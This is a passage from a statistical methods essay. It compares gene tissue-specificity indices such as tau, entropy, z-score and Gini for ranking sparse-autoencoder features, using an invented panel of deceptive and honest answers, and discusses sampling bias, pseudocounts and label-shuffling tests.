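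On a small panel, z cannot get very large, because an extreme value raises the standard deviation by which the formula then divides. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, met this limit in data from backup servers whose disks worked in groups of 14. When they scored how busy each disk was relative to its group, no score among some 600,000 disks exceeded 3.474. The team that supplied the data put this down to physical constraints, but it was arithmetic. If $k$ of $n$ values are equally high and the rest are equally low, the high ones have a z-score of

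$$z = \sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-k)}{nk}}$$

and Chamness and Traylor proved that, with $k$ outliers making up less than half the sample, none can score higher. With one high value this becomes $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 3.474 for 14 disks and 2.04 for six conditions. With two high values among six, the limit is 1.29. A feature for two conditions will therefore always look weak by this measure, however cleanly it separates them from the other four.

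A fixed cut-off is therefore harder to reach on panels with fewer conditions. A cut-off of 2 is close to the maximum for six conditions and impossible to reach for five, where the maximum is 1.79. A cut-off of 3 requires at least 11 conditions. The maximum also depends on how the standard deviation is defined. The weighted formula of Bondhus and colleagues divides by the total weight, which is equivalent to dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ when the weights are equal. This raises the maximum for six conditions to $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.24.

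The z-score is rescaled in different ways, which can also cause confusion. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi divide z by its maximum possible value, giving the leading feature a score of 0.89. The software package tspex, whose documentation page *Tissue-specificity metrics* lists twelve indices, first shifts z upwards so that the result runs from 0 to 1, giving the same feature 0.95. On tspex's scale, a score of 0.5 means only that the condition is average for that feature.

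### Where the indices disagree

Two other indices are common in genetics. The tissue specificity index (TSI) is the highest value's share of the total:

$$\text{TSI} = \frac{x_{\max}}{\sum_i x_i}$$

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, sorts the values from lowest to highest and compares the top of the list with the bottom. In the version that reaches 1 for activity in a single condition, it is

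$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,x_{(i)}}{(n-1)\sum_i x_i}$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest value. The four features score as follows:

| Feature | Tau | Entropy score | Highest z | Gini | TSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Rare | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dense | 0.33 | 0.01 | 2.04 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Shared | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.29 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

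Tau ranks the leading feature above the shared one, but entropy ranks it below because of its four low rates of 2% to 4%. If those rates were zero, the leading feature's tau would rise only from 0.85 to 0.90, but its entropy score would jump from 0.36 to 0.64, just above the shared feature's 0.61. Entropy rises steeply as a share moves away from zero, so a little activity in each of many conditions lowers the entropy score a lot. Tau falls only in proportion to the rate, so a condition at a twentieth of the maximum lowers it a twentieth as much as a condition at the maximum would.

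Whether tau or entropy is preferable depends on where the scatter comes from. If it comes from mislabelled texts and stray weak activations, entropy gives it too much weight, and a higher activation threshold may change the ranking. If the feature really does respond weakly to many kinds of text, entropy is a useful warning. Neither index is enough to determine which of the two features is better for finding lies. The shared feature cannot distinguish lies from truth, yet its tau is only 0.05 lower than the leading feature's.

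Tau also doesn't show that the shared feature is most active in two conditions. Geneticists usually assign a gene to the tissue where it is most active, and *Robust and rigorous identification of tissue-specific genes by statistically extending tau score* objects that this allows only one tissue per gene. For genes with a high tau, it estimates an interval below the highest value and also assigns the gene to any other tissue whose value falls within that interval. Applied to the shared feature, this rule would assign it to both honest and deceptive answers, making it obvious that the feature isn't specific to deception.

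The z-score is most clearly misleading for the dense feature, which gets the maximum, 2.04, the same as a feature that fires in only one condition. Subtracting the mean removes the constant background of 60%, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the remaining differences, so z reflects only the shape of the profile, one condition above five equal ones. A feature that fired on 601 lies and on exactly 600 texts in every other condition would also score 2.04. In real data, random differences among the other five conditions would usually lower the score. But a high z alone does not show that a feature rarely fires in the other conditions, so a researcher who ranks by z also needs to check the background rate.

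The rare feature gets the highest possible score from every index in the table. None of the indices accounts for the number of texts behind a row, so three texts count as much as three hundred.

TSI and tau rank features in the same order on any one panel, because $S$ is $1/\text{TSI}$ and tau is therefore $(n - 1/\text{TSI})/(n-1)$. They differ only in how they space the scores.

### Logarithms and units

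Geneticists usually take logarithms of expression levels before scoring them. The levels range over several orders of magnitude and are roughly log-normally distributed, so on the raw scale a very high level in one tissue can make the levels in all the others look close to zero. The standard formula is $\log_2(1+x)$, which adds 1 because zero has no logarithm.

Without the logarithm, multiplying a whole row by 100 leaves tau, entropy and z unchanged, so they do not depend on units. Adding 1 makes them depend on units, because 1 is large compared with a rate of 0.02 but small compared with a rate of 20.

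| Treatment of the rates | Leading | Dense | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logarithm, any unit | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| $\log_2(1+x)$, fractions of texts | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| $\log_2(1+x)$, per cent of texts | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| $\log_2(1+x)$, texts per 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

The entries are values of tau. Switching from fractions to percentages lowers the leading feature from 0.83 to 0.57, well below the shared feature, even though the feature itself has not changed. The shared feature stays at 0.80 because its rates are all either zero or equal to the maximum, and the logarithm does not change those ratios. Entropy has the same problem. In per cent, taking logarithms lowers the leading feature's entropy score from 0.36 to 0.08.

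In genetics, standard units limit the problem, though practice still varies. Golomb and colleagues set values below 1 to zero and then take $\log(x+1)$. The tobacco study *A gene expression atlas of Nicotiana tabacum across various tissues* uses a floor of 0.1. It calls a transcript specific only if its tau exceeds 0.85 and its highest level exceeds 5 units, which excludes barely active transcripts however concentrated their expression is. *A Pan-Cancer Analysis of microRNA Tissue Specificity and Its Association with Dysregulation* adds 1 before taking logarithms and uses a cut-off of 0.8. Degalez, Bardou and Lagarrigue (2024), in *GEGA (Gallus Enriched Gene Annotation)*, an atlas of chicken genes, publish tau with and without logarithms because the results are so sensitive to the choice of indicator.

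For firing rates, it is simplest to omit the logarithm. Rates cannot exceed 100%, so one condition cannot dominate the others as the pancreas does for glycoprotein 2. Mean activations may vary enough to justify a logarithm, but $\log_2(1+x)$ would make the score depend on each SAE's arbitrary scale. Dividing each feature's activations by the reference value used to set its threshold before taking the logarithm would at least treat all features the same way.

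A little evidence from biology suggests that tau gives sensible results on something like a firing rate. *Evolution of chemosensory tissues and cells across ecologically diverse Drosophilids*, a study of fruit flies, computed tau across groups of similar cells, first from a gene's mean expression in each group and then from the percentage of cells in which the gene was active. The two distributions of tau were very similar. This suggests that whether a gene is active in a cell carries much of the information, though the same genes may not have scored highest both times.

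### The benchmark behind tau's reputation

Tau's standing in genetics owes a great deal to the comparison that Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi published in 2016. Before it, researchers had seldom justified their choice of index. The benchmark covers nine measures. Besides tau, entropy, z, Gini and TSI, it includes these four:

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | $\dfrac{n - m}{n-1}$, where $m$ is the number of tissues above a threshold | Active and inactive tissues, whatever the level |
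| SPM | $x_c \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$ (tspex's version) | One tissue's value with the length of the whole row as a vector |
| Expression enrichment (EE) | $\dfrac{x_c}{\sum_i x_i} \cdot \dfrac{\sum_i s_i}{s_c}$, where $s_i$ is the summed expression of all genes in tissue $i$ | The gene's share in one tissue with that tissue's share of all expression |
| PEM | $\log_{10}(\text{EE})$ | The same, on a logarithmic scale |

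EE and PEM adjust for overall differences between conditions, which could be useful for language models. If nearly all features fire more often in one condition, perhaps because its texts are longer, $s_c$ is larger for that condition, which lowers its scores.

The main data were RNA-sequencing measurements from 27 human tissues and 22 mouse tissues. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi set values below 1 to zero, took logarithms, averaged the replicates of each tissue and removed genes that were not active in any tissue. They then converted every specificity measure to a scale from 0 to 1. Because z, SPM, EE and PEM give a separate score for each tissue, they used each gene's highest score.

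They first tested how well scores from a few tissues match scores from many. They drew 1,000 random sets of five human tissues, recomputed each index and correlated the results with the scores from all 27 tissues. Tau, Gini, Counts, PEM and entropy had mean correlations above 0.4. TSI, SPM and EE fell between 0 and 0.2, and the correlation for z was negative. The pattern was the same in mouse, but the correlations were weaker. Even the higher correlations are modest, and they depend heavily on whether a set includes the testis. Among sets of 21 to 26 tissues, the ones that agreed worst with the full set also all lacked the testis. The brain was the next most influential tissue.

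The small number of tissues can explain at least part of the poor result for z. A set of five usually omits the one tissue where a specific gene is active, so the score depends on the small differences that remain. Because a constant background cancels out, a nearly flat housekeeping gene can then have as high a z as any other gene. This would make z unreliable on small sets, but it does not obviously explain why the correlation is negative.

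The next test compared scores between humans and mice. The two species inherited most of their genes from a common ancestor, and a gene confined to the liver in one is usually confined to the liver in the other. A good index should therefore give similar scores to the human and mouse versions of a gene. On the 16 tissues available for both species, the correlation between human and mouse scores was above 0.69 for every measure except z.

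Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi also tested genes whose function suggests where they should be active. Three groups should be tissue-specific: genes for sperm production (testis), nervous-system processes (brain and other neural tissues) and breaking down foreign chemicals (liver and kidney). Genes for protein folding, membrane organisation and RNA splicing should be active everywhere. All nine measures correctly identified these last three groups as broadly active. For the tissue-specific groups, only tau placed more genes near 1 than near 0. With a common cut-off of 0.8, nearly every gene that any other measure classed as specific was also specific by tau, and tau identified more. The additional genes with their highest activity in the brain or testis were enriched for brain or testis functions, so they were probably real cases that the other measures had missed.

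Without the log transformation, all the measures gave higher specificity scores, and the group of broadly active genes sometimes disappeared entirely from the tau scores. The scores also generally agreed less between subsets of tissues and between species. Quantile normalisation, which forces the values in every tissue to have the same distribution, had almost no effect.

Every index fell as a gene's mean expression rose. In the RNA-sequencing data, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.93, and the z-score's was the weakest. Some of this follows from the arithmetic, because genes active in few tissues have lower averages. But specific genes also tended to have lower expression in the tissues where they were most active, which the arithmetic doesn't explain. If features follow the same pattern, rarely active ones would get the highest scores, and some of that could be sampling error.

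### Why tau won, and what that means for features

Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi concluded that tau was the best overall measure, with Gini close behind and Counts surprisingly good if the threshold is well chosen. They found PEM acceptable when a score for each tissue is needed. Tau's advantage was that it spread genes out along its range, whereas most other measures squeezed all but the most extreme genes towards zero.

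Some of tau's advantage comes from its scale. Tau and TSI rank genes identically, yet tau came first and TSI did badly. In the benchmark, genes with a tau between 0.85 and 0.95 had a TSI between 0.2 and 0.43, as the conversion formula predicts for 27 tissues. This compression affects the correlation of raw scores, but correlating ranks would have given the same result for both indices.

Using the same cut-off of 0.8 for every index also favoured tau. On 27 tissues, a TSI of 0.8 corresponds to a tau of 0.99, so this cut-off was far stricter for TSI. For example, a gene that is equally active in two tissues and silent in the other 25 has a tau and Gini of 0.96, an entropy score of 0.79, a rescaled z of 0.69 and a TSI of 0.50. Only its tau and Gini exceed the cut-off. Two of the three groups of specific genes had more than one expected tissue, which probably made them easier to detect with tau.

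A researcher looking for deception features would not get much from this. They would normally rank the features and inspect the top hundred, and compressing the scale does not change the ranking. A high score for features that respond to two conditions is not clearly a benefit either, because the second condition might be honest answers. In genetics, the worry was that an index would miss specific genes. False positives matter more when a researcher has a dictionary of a hundred thousand features and time to examine a few dozen, and the benchmark did not measure how many features with no real preference each index would classify as specific.

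The tests that established tau's merits are also hard to repeat on a language model. A second SAE trained on the same model could take the place of the mouse data, but only 30% of features recurred in one of Paulo and Belrose's experiments. At that rate, most features would have no counterpart. Features also lack an established catalogue of functions like the one for genes. Finally, tau did well on data where expression below a threshold counted as zero, and nobody has worked out an equivalent threshold for firing rates.

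A later comparison in genetics gives a less favourable picture. Everaert, Volders and colleagues (2020), in *SPECS*, took 1,000 genes with low, stable activity and artificially raised 50 of them in one tissue, so they knew which genes should rank highest. When the increase was at most 50 counts per gene, their own index ranked those genes higher than tau, z, Gini and TSI did. The SPECS index estimates how often a random sample from one tissue exceeds a random sample from another, so it uses the spread within each tissue, which the other indices lose by averaging the samples. The researchers were testing their own method and so had an interest in the outcome, but weakly active genes are the closest match to most SAE features. The spread matters for mean activations but much less for firing rates, because the proportion of texts on which a feature fires already determines the spread of a yes-or-no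 measurement.

On neural networks themselves, the nearest equivalent to the 2016 benchmark comes from image recognition. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared selectivity measures on thousands of units in AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One measure was a close relative of the indices here, the difference between a unit's mean activity on its best class and on all other classes, divided by their sum:

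$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

Gale and colleagues also measured the share of the 60 most activating images that came from a single class. The measures gave different estimates, and both this one and the previous one were misleadingly high. The units that scored best missed most images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. Gale and colleagues concluded that hit rates and false-alarm rates describe a unit better.

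Like tau and entropy, the ratio handles inactive units poorly and would give the rare feature a perfect score of 1. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) trained image networks to have more or less selective units, and found that raising this kind of index did not always raise the share of a unit's strongest responses that came from one class. The paper suggests this is because a network can maximise the index simply by making its units fire less often.

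## Why rarely active features score as specific

The rare feature in the invented panel fired only on three lies, and every index gave it the highest possible score. Weakly expressed genes also tend to score high. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi tested nine measures, and all of them fell as mean expression rose. Tau and entropy use only the ratios between a gene's values, so their formulas do not favour weakly expressed genes. The pattern must come from the data, and it has two sources.

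Rarely active features can score as specific because of a structural effect or a sampling effect. In the structural effect, a feature active in only one condition has a low average across all conditions, so its high score is correct. In the sampling effect, a feature with no preference can score high because its few firings fall unevenly across conditions by chance. Both effects matter for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that some SAE features are active on nearly all inputs, while many rarely fire.

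### The structural effect

Rearranging the formula for tau gives a unit's mean over the $n$ conditions:

$$\bar{x} = x_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\tau\right)$$

If two features have the same highest rate, the one with the higher tau must have the lower mean. Across six conditions, a feature that peaks at 40% has a mean of 40% when tau is 0, 11.7% when tau is 0.85 (the leading feature's value) and 6.7% when tau is 1. None of these differences comes from measurement error.

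The gap is much wider in ordinary text, where lies make up far less than a sixth of the total. If one text in 10,000 contains a lie, a perfect deception feature fires only on that text. A researcher who discards features that rarely fire in ordinary text could therefore discard the deception features they are looking for.

Roberts and Josephs (2023), in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, had to deal with this effect in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. They wanted to know whether treatment-specific genes evolve under weaker natural selection, so they combined RNA-sequencing data from over 300 studies and computed tau across treatments, such as cold or drought, instead of tissues. Expression level also predicts how fast a gene evolves, so they needed a measure of expression level that did not simply repeat the information in tau.

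A gene's expression can be averaged over every experiment or only over those where it reaches at least 5 transcripts per million (TPM), a unit that measures a gene's share of the RNA in a sample. Leaving out the low values weakened the correlation between mean expression and tau in leaves and the other tissues. A gene's average no longer fell just because the gene was inactive under most treatments.

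Roberts and Josephs found the same correlation between tau and mean expression in simulated data. They generated 1,000 random tables with five groups of five experiments, drawing every value from one distribution in which at least 60% of values were zero. No simulated gene was truly specific to any group, so all the differences in tau came from chance. The correlation can therefore arise without real specificity.

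The equivalent for SAE features is to record how often a feature fires separately from how strongly it activates when it does. This measures strength more cleanly but does not correct tau. Roberts and Josephs left the low values out of only the average, so a tau inflated by chance would have stayed inflated.

### Three firings over six conditions

To see the size of the sampling effect, suppose a feature fires on three texts and its true firing rate is the same in all six conditions, so its true tau is 0. Each firing is equally likely to land in any condition, which gives $6^3 = 216$ equally likely outcomes. The three firings land in different conditions in $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$ of these outcomes, exactly two share a condition in 90, and all three share a condition in 6.

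| Where the firings land | Outcomes out of 216 | Tau | Entropy score | Highest z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different conditions | 120 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Two in one condition, one in another | 90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.79 |
| All in one condition | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Average, weighted by outcomes | 216 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.31 |

A tau of 0 is impossible here, because three firings cannot cover six conditions. The lowest possible score is 0.60, and the average is 0.74.

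The leading feature, which fires on 40% of lies, has a tau of 0.85. A feature with three firings and no preference scores higher in 96 of the 216 possible outcomes, or 44% of the time. Entropy does even worse, because the leading feature scores 0.36 and a feature with three firings ranks above it however those firings are distributed.

A feature that fires three times, at random with respect to behaviour, has a 1 in 216 chance of firing only on deceptive answers. If a dictionary contains 20,000 such features, about 93 of them will fire only on deception. They would nearly fill a list of the top hundred candidates, with the same scores as features that really are specific to lies. Each additional firing divides the expected number of these false candidates by six, leaving about 15 at four firings and about three at five.

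These figures assume no preference at all, but a feature that responds to the scenario is more likely to look specific to lies by chance. The shared feature, for example, fires equally often on honest and deceptive answers. If such a feature fired only three times, all three firings would land on lies one time in eight, 27 times as often as for a feature with no preference. Comparison with the honest answers can show that the feature isn't specific to lies only if it fires often enough.

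The calculation also assumes that the firings are independent. Suppose a feature responds to a company name that appears in only one prompt, and the model lied in all three of its answers to that prompt. The three firings amount to one observation, and the feature was certain to get a perfect score.

### What more firings change

As a feature with no preference fires more often, its tau and entropy score approach their true values of zero, but its highest z-score hardly changes.

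| Firings | Expected tau | Expected entropy score | Expected highest z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.31 |
| 300 | 0.18 | Below 0.01 | About 1.3 |
| 30,000 | 0.02 | Below 0.001 | About 1.3 |

The last row needs a larger panel, since the invented one has only 6,000 texts. Chance differences between conditions grow with the square root of the number of firings, so they shrink relative to the counts. With 100 times as many firings, the relative differences are a tenth as large, and tau falls by roughly the same factor. The entropy index falls about a hundredfold, because it depends on the square of these differences when the counts are nearly even. Tau therefore needs much more data than the entropy index, and its expected value is still 0.43 at 30 firings.

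If a feature has no preference for any condition, the highest condition's distance from the mean and the standard deviation it is divided by are both due to chance. Both grow at the same rate as the feature fires more, so their ratio doesn't depend on the number of firings.

The z-score therefore fails to separate noise from signal at any firing rate, whereas tau favours rare features in particular. The leading feature's highest z is 1.82. A feature with no preference and three firings exceeds that only if all three fall in the same condition, which happens about 3% of the time. With 30,000 firings, it exceeds 1.82 about 5% of the time. Among 20,000 such features, about 1,000 would exceed it, and deception would be the top condition for about 170 of those. Tau and entropy would give all of these features scores close to zero.

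Observing more firings does not correct for differences in how a researcher collected the data for each condition. Roberts and Josephs found that most genes looked less treatment-specific after they corrected for unrecorded differences between experiments, which can include humidity or watering schedules. A panel has the same weakness if, for example, its refusals come from one set of prompts and its honest answers from another. A feature that responds to the wording of the prompts could then score as specific to refusal.

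### How much of the pattern is chance: the zebra finch

Ekblom, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Digital gene expression analysis of the zebra finch genome*, measured the sampling effect in real data. They sequenced RNA from six tissues and assembled the reads into about 50,000 contigs, longer sequences that usually cover part of a gene. The median contig had six reads, an average of one per tissue.

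With so few reads, even a housekeeping gene will seldom get a low tau. If a gene is equally active in six equally sampled tissues, six reads will include one from each tissue only 1.5% of the time. Ekblom and colleagues found few contigs with very low scores, but four well-known housekeeping genes with many more reads (326 to 12,397 each) scored only 0.15 to 0.21.

Tau correlated at −0.29 with the logarithm of a contig's total expression. Ekblom and colleagues ran a simulation for each of the 452 expression levels in their data to find out how much of this correlation came from sampling. They kept the relative levels between tissues constant and drew new overall levels from the full distribution. This removed any real connection between specificity and overall level, so any remaining correlation had to be an artefact. The average simulated correlation was −0.12, significantly weaker than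 the observed one.

They concluded that the sampling bias is real but too weak to explain the whole correlation. The rest of the correlation may not reflect interesting biology, because the structural effect also lowers the total expression of specific genes. The simulation may also underestimate the bias, since it used relative expression levels estimated from few reads.

Ekblom and colleagues took two precautions against sampling error. They discarded every tau based on three or fewer reads, and they entered 2 TPM instead of zero for tissues where they detected no expression. In their six libraries, one read equalled about 2.5 to 4 TPM, so they treated an undetected gene as if it had slightly less than one read.

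Two immune-related genes show what these precautions do. In a comparison that added brain data from another source, *CD1A* had about 16 reads from the spleen, one from the liver and none from the other five tissues. It scored 0.82, but with zeros in place of the 2 TPM it would have scored 0.96 on the same logarithmic scale. *CIITA* had three reads, all from the spleen, so Ekblom and colleagues gave it no score. The spleen is an immune organ, and most of the related genes were most active there, so the rule meant to remove chance results probably removed a genuine one here.

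Other geneticists treat low values in the opposite way. The Scots pine study *Atlas of tissue-specific and tissue-preferential gene expression* sets values below 1 to zero before computing tau, to exclude expression with little support. This removes some noise but can also create perfect scores. A gene with a level of 1.5 in one tissue and 0.9 in five others has a tau of 0.40 on the raw values, but a tau of 1 after the 0.9s are set to zero.

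### Weak genes in the chicken

Jehl, Muret and colleagues (2020), in *An integrative atlas of chicken long non-coding genes and their annotations*, separated genes by expression level before looking at their tau scores. They compared protein-coding genes with long non-coding genes, whose RNA is not translated into protein, in 21 tissues with eight samples of each. Expression of the non-coding genes was on average 18 times lower.

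Genes of both kinds that stayed below 1 TPM even in their most active tissue had tau scores clustered near 1, with many at exactly 1. Scores for protein-coding genes that reached 1 TPM instead had peaks around 0.4, around 0.95 and at 1.

| Genes | Share of protein-coding genes with tau of at least 0.95 | Share of long non-coding genes with tau of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All expressed genes | 9.8% | 25.2% |
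| Genes that reach 1 TPM in some tissue | 6% | 13.4% |

These percentages imply that over 40% of the weaker protein-coding genes passed the cut-off of 0.95, compared with 6% of the stronger ones. The structural effect cannot explain this by itself, because Jehl and colleagues divided the genes by their highest expression level, not their average. Sampling error probably explains much of the difference, although some genes may truly be both weakly expressed and confined to one tissue.

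Much of the specificity in the atlas is real. The gene *PLN*, which regulates a calcium pump in heart muscle, had a tau of 1 because it was active only in the heart. Jehl and colleagues also had a second, independent dataset, in which 208 of the 247 genes that were liver-specific in the 21-tissue data were liver-specific again. The second dataset had only five tissues, which makes it easier for a gene to count as specific, but chance could not produce that much overlap. However, they did not examine weak genes separately, so it is unclear how many of those genes' perfect scores would recur.

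The atlas also shows that a minimum expression level does not guarantee enough data. When Jehl and colleagues built new gene models, they first required expression of at least 0.1 TPM. Some models passed with only one or two reads, so the researchers also required at least five reads. A feature's firing rate can mislead in the same way, because 0.3% could mean three firings in 1,000 texts or 300 in 100,000.

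### When rare units really are specific

Researchers studying long non-coding genes have argued over whether rarely active units are genuinely specific. In *Single-cell profiling of lncRNA expression during Ebola virus infection in rhesus macaques*, Santus, Sopena-Rios and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in 38,067 individual immune cells. Their specificity index, Upsilon, uses the proportion of cells in which a gene is active, which is analogous to the proportion of texts in which a feature fires. Non-coding genes scored as more specific to one cell type than protein-coding genes, but the difference disappeared when the team compared genes active in the same number of cells. They found the same in human blood cells.

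Muret, Klopp and colleagues (2017), in *Long noncoding RNA repertoire in chicken liver and adipose tissue*, reached a different result with two tissues and 16 birds. On average, 24% of non-coding genes were specific to one of the tissues, compared with 3.5% of protein-coding genes. The gap was similar when they compared non-coding and protein-coding genes with similar expression levels. Sampling error is a less likely explanation because a gene counted as active in a tissue only if it passed the threshold in at least 10 of the 16 birds.

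The two results may be compatible, because the researchers held different variables constant. Santus and colleagues found that non-coding genes were active in fewer cells than protein-coding genes with the same median expression. Comparing genes at the same expression level, as Muret and colleagues did, can therefore leave a difference in how widely they are active. This suggests that firing rate is a better basis than mean activation for comparing SAE features. The non-coding genes' specificity may still be real despite the macaque result, because a gene that works in only one cell type will also be active in few cells. The number of cells can therefore account for the higher scores whether or not those scores are correct.

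There is a little evidence of both possibilities in SAEs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared when features fired to find those with no counterpart in a reference SAE. These apparently novel features had a median firing rate of 0.8% to 1.0%, compared with at least 2.5% for the shared ones. The paper attributes a substantial part of the apparent novelty to firing rate alone. Novelty is not the same as specificity, but the result shows that rarity can distort other comparisons between features.

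However, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often a feature fired and how interpretable it was. One of the most interpretable features fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples, or 0.03%. Its description, a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle below the lungs), predicted where it fired with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Those 159 firings are ample evidence of what the feature responds to. At the same rate, it would fire about twice on a panel of 6,000 texts, and its tau would be at least 0.80 whatever it responded to.

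## Correcting for rarity and testing against chance

Rarely active features can fill a list of candidates by luck. To prevent this, researchers can drop them, lower their scores, compare their scores with those expected by chance, or check them on new texts. Most of these remedies also exclude some genuine features for rare behaviours.

### A minimum number of firings

The simplest remedy is a floor that excludes every feature that fires on fewer than a set number of texts. Geneticists do the same with weakly expressed genes. *Robust and rigorous identification of tissue-specific genes by statistically extending tau score* ignores the tau of any gene with expression below 10 units in every tissue. In the GTEx data, this rule excluded 2,788 genes, slightly more than the 2,782 that the method classified as specific.

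On the invented panel, a floor of 30 firings would remove the rare feature, but it would not make tau reliable, because a feature with 30 firings and no preference still has an expected tau of 0.43. The floor would also remove a perfect detector for any kind of lie that makes up less than 3% of the deceptive answers. The version of LAPE for SAE features uses a much higher floor of 10%.

A floor can remove a larger share of one group of units than of another. When Santus and colleagues compared long non-coding genes with protein-coding genes in macaque blood cells, they kept only genes active in more than 60 cells. That removed 55% of the non-coding genes but only 17% of the protein-coding ones. If deception features fire less often than features for ordinary topics, a floor will remove a larger share of them too.

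Some statistical methods require a very high floor on feature activity. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for features related to the sentiment of film reviews, but tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 because the method needs more texts than features. Two of the ten features with the strongest results fired on only 5% to 7% of the sentences. Less active features can evidently carry a strong signal, and Enkhbayar did not test the other 98% of the dictionary.

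Labels, like features, need a minimum number of occurrences. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained SAEs on two small language models and looked for the token most over-represented where each feature fires. It used an enrichment ratio, the token's frequency where the feature fires divided by its frequency overall. If a feature catches every occurrence of a token, the ratio reduces to the total number of tokens divided by the number of firings, so the rarest features score highest. The twelve features initially ranked "most selective" were matched to tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times. The researchers then required each token to occur at least 60 times.

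### Adding a pseudocount

A pseudocount keeps rare features in the ranking but lowers their scores. The researcher adds the same number to the feature's count in every condition before computing the index. Adding 5 changes the rare feature's counts from 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 to 8, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5. Each of the five lower counts is now below the maximum by a fraction of $1 - 5/8$, so tau drops from 1 to 0.375. The leading feature's counts run from 20 to 400, so its tau drops only from 0.85 to 0.84.

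Much depends on the number added. If all $k$ of a feature's firings are in one condition, a pseudocount of $a$ gives

$$\tau = \frac{k}{k+a}$$

The pseudocount is therefore the number of firings at which a seemingly perfect feature scores 0.5.

| Pseudocount | Tau, rare feature (3 firings) | Tau, 30 firings, all on lies | Tau, leading feature | Firings a one-condition feature needs to outrank the leading feature |
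|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 86 |

Ekblom and colleagues gave undetected genes slightly less than one read, which is close to the case in the second row. Nothing in the data shows that 5 is the right value. A researcher who expects a behaviour to be rare should choose a smaller number and accept more false candidates.

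A pseudocount also removes only some of the bias. With 5 added to every count, a feature with no preference has an expected tau of about 0.17 at three firings, 0.27 at 30 and 0.17 at 300. The inflation is much smaller than before, but it now peaks among moderately rare features.

Conditions of different sizes need different pseudocounts. Suppose the panel had only 200 refusals. Adding 5 to every count would give the rare feature a rate of 0.8% on lies and 2.5% on refusals, so it would look like a refusal feature even though it has never fired on a refusal. Adding the same rate of 0.5% to every condition, which is 1 for refusals and 5 for each of the others, avoids this.

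### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the condition labels directly measures how high a feature would score by chance. The researcher keeps the feature's firing record for each text fixed, randomly reassigns the labels among the texts, recomputes tau, and repeats this many times. The feature fires equally often in every shuffle, so the resulting tau values form a null distribution matched to its firing rate.

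The observed tau can then be expressed as a standardised score:

$$\frac{\tau - \bar{\tau}_0}{s_0}$$

where $\bar{\tau}_0$ and $s_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of tau over the shuffles. This is not the across-condition z-score, because it compares the whole profile with what the same number of firings would produce by chance.

| Feature | Tau | Average tau after shuffling | Difference | Standardised score | Highest across-condition z |
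|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.73 | About 17 | 1.82 |
| Rare | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.7 | 2.04 |
| Dense | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.30 | About 23 | 2.04 |
| Shared | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.69 | About 17 | 1.29 |

The rare feature now ranks last, but the dense feature ranks first, even though it fires on 60% of texts in every other condition. With 3,900 firings, its tau varies little by chance, so even a mild preference produces a high standardised score. This score measures how strong the evidence is that a feature has some preference, but finding deception features depends on how large that preference is. The score therefore works better as a threshold than as a ranking. Features that pass the threshold are better ranked by tau minus its shuffled average.

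Shuffled values of tau are not normally distributed, particularly for rare features, so the threshold should be set on a p-value, the share of shuffles that give a tau at least as high as the real labels do. For the rare feature, this is 6 in 216, or 0.028.

The permutation test should shuffle condition labels between whole texts, so that all the tokens in a text keep the same label. Suppose a feature fires only on 40 tokens of a single refusal. Shuffling individual tokens scatters those firings over all six conditions, so tau averages about 0.4 and the real value of 1 looks highly significant. If whole texts are shuffled instead, the firings always fall in one condition and tau is always 1, so the test correctly finds no evidence that the feature is specific to refusals. The same error occurs in brain research. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance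 Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares ways of testing whether brain activity follows a stimulus over time. Shuffling single time points destroyed the signal's smoothness and gave by far the narrowest null distribution, so the test found effects too easily.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, shuffled whole completions. They sampled 4,000 completions from a small Qwen model, half to introspective prompts such as "what fascinates you?" and half to practical prompts such as requests for recipes, and looked for features behind the model's philosophical vocabulary. Each of the 40 prompts supplied 100 completions, which resemble each other, so their null distribution was probably still too narrow. When every completion of a prompt has the same label, it would be safer to keep them together in the shuffle.

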